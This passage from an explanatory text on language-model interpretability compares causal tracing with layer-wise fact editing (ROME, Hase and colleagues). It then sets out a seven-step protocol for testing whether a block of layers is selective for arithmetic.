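Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. The matrix C summarises the inputs that W usually receives and keeps the edit from disturbing other facts more than necessary. On one standard test, 99.8% of the edits took effect. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

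*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer at which to edit each fact. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing found where a fact is stored, edits should have worked better at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

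These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with noise in it, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates.

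Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, whereas editing depends on where a change can override that information. For example, if layer 10 adds 7 to an answer that started at 0, an editor can change the result to 4 by making layer 20 add −3, even though layer 20 never contained the 7.

Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle feed-forward part could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 15 shows only that the layer can hold the new fact, not that it held the original one. Hase and colleagues suggest much the same, but they find it surprising because they expected layers to depend heavily on their order. It is less surprising given the experiments in which Sun and colleagues, among others, reordered the middle layers.

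Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, but they can check that choice directly by comparing edits in different layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, where it pointed to layers 3 to 10. The paper also compared edits in eight candidate ranges of layers, using the same 1,000 facts for each.

Repeating layers can also show where to change a capability without showing where it is computed. If repeating a block improves arithmetic, the block is a useful place to intervene, but the arithmetic may still happen elsewhere, for example in later layers that benefit from a cleaner input.

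### A fair test

Suppose a researcher suspects that block (15, 20) of a 36-layer model is selective for arithmetic. A test that guards against these errors would include these steps.

1. Choose the block on one set of questions, then test it once on new ones, since the best of many blocks always owes something to luck. The new set should be large. If the altered path changes whether an answer is right on 10% of questions, the standard error of a small difference in accuracy is about √(0.1/n), which is 3.2 points with 100 questions and 1 point with 1,000.

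2. Run other blocks of the same length as controls. The model has 32 five-layer blocks, and 23 of them don't overlap with the chosen one. If the chosen block were nothing special, it would have the largest effect of these 24 about 4% of the time. The first and last layers are unfair controls for a skip, though, because skipping them harms almost everything. Leaving out the first six layers and the last four reduces the controls to 13, so even a first place would happen by chance 7% of the time.

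3. Replace the block's output with its average and with outputs from other inputs, as well as skipping it. If the skip does no harm, skip the block again together with other blocks, in case one of them is a backup.

4. Test several abilities with tasks of similar length and difficulty. For arithmetic, these should include recall, grammar and some task that needs exact symbols but no calculation, such as closing brackets. Then look for a second block with the opposite pattern of losses.

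5. Use more than one prompt format and more than one score, including both written answers and comparisons of probabilities, because a change in format can pass for a change in ability. The same applies to scores that select layers. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) used two of them to choose eight layers to remove from Llama-2-7B. Block Influence chose layers between 21 and 29, a measure of how errors grow from layer to layer chose layers between 7 and 14, and the two lists had no layer in common.

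6. Match the computation. Repeating five of 36 layers costs 14% more per token, so the repeat should beat both the unaltered model with 14% longer answers and repeats of other five-layer blocks, which cost the same.

7. Repeat the whole test on other models, preferably from different families. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic correction between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Phi, although it was common in the five other families. The prediction should be specific enough to fail, for example that the most sensitive block for arithmetic lies between 40% and 60% of the way up the stack. A selective block found at a different depth in every model could still be real, but it would tell researchers little about where to look in the next one.
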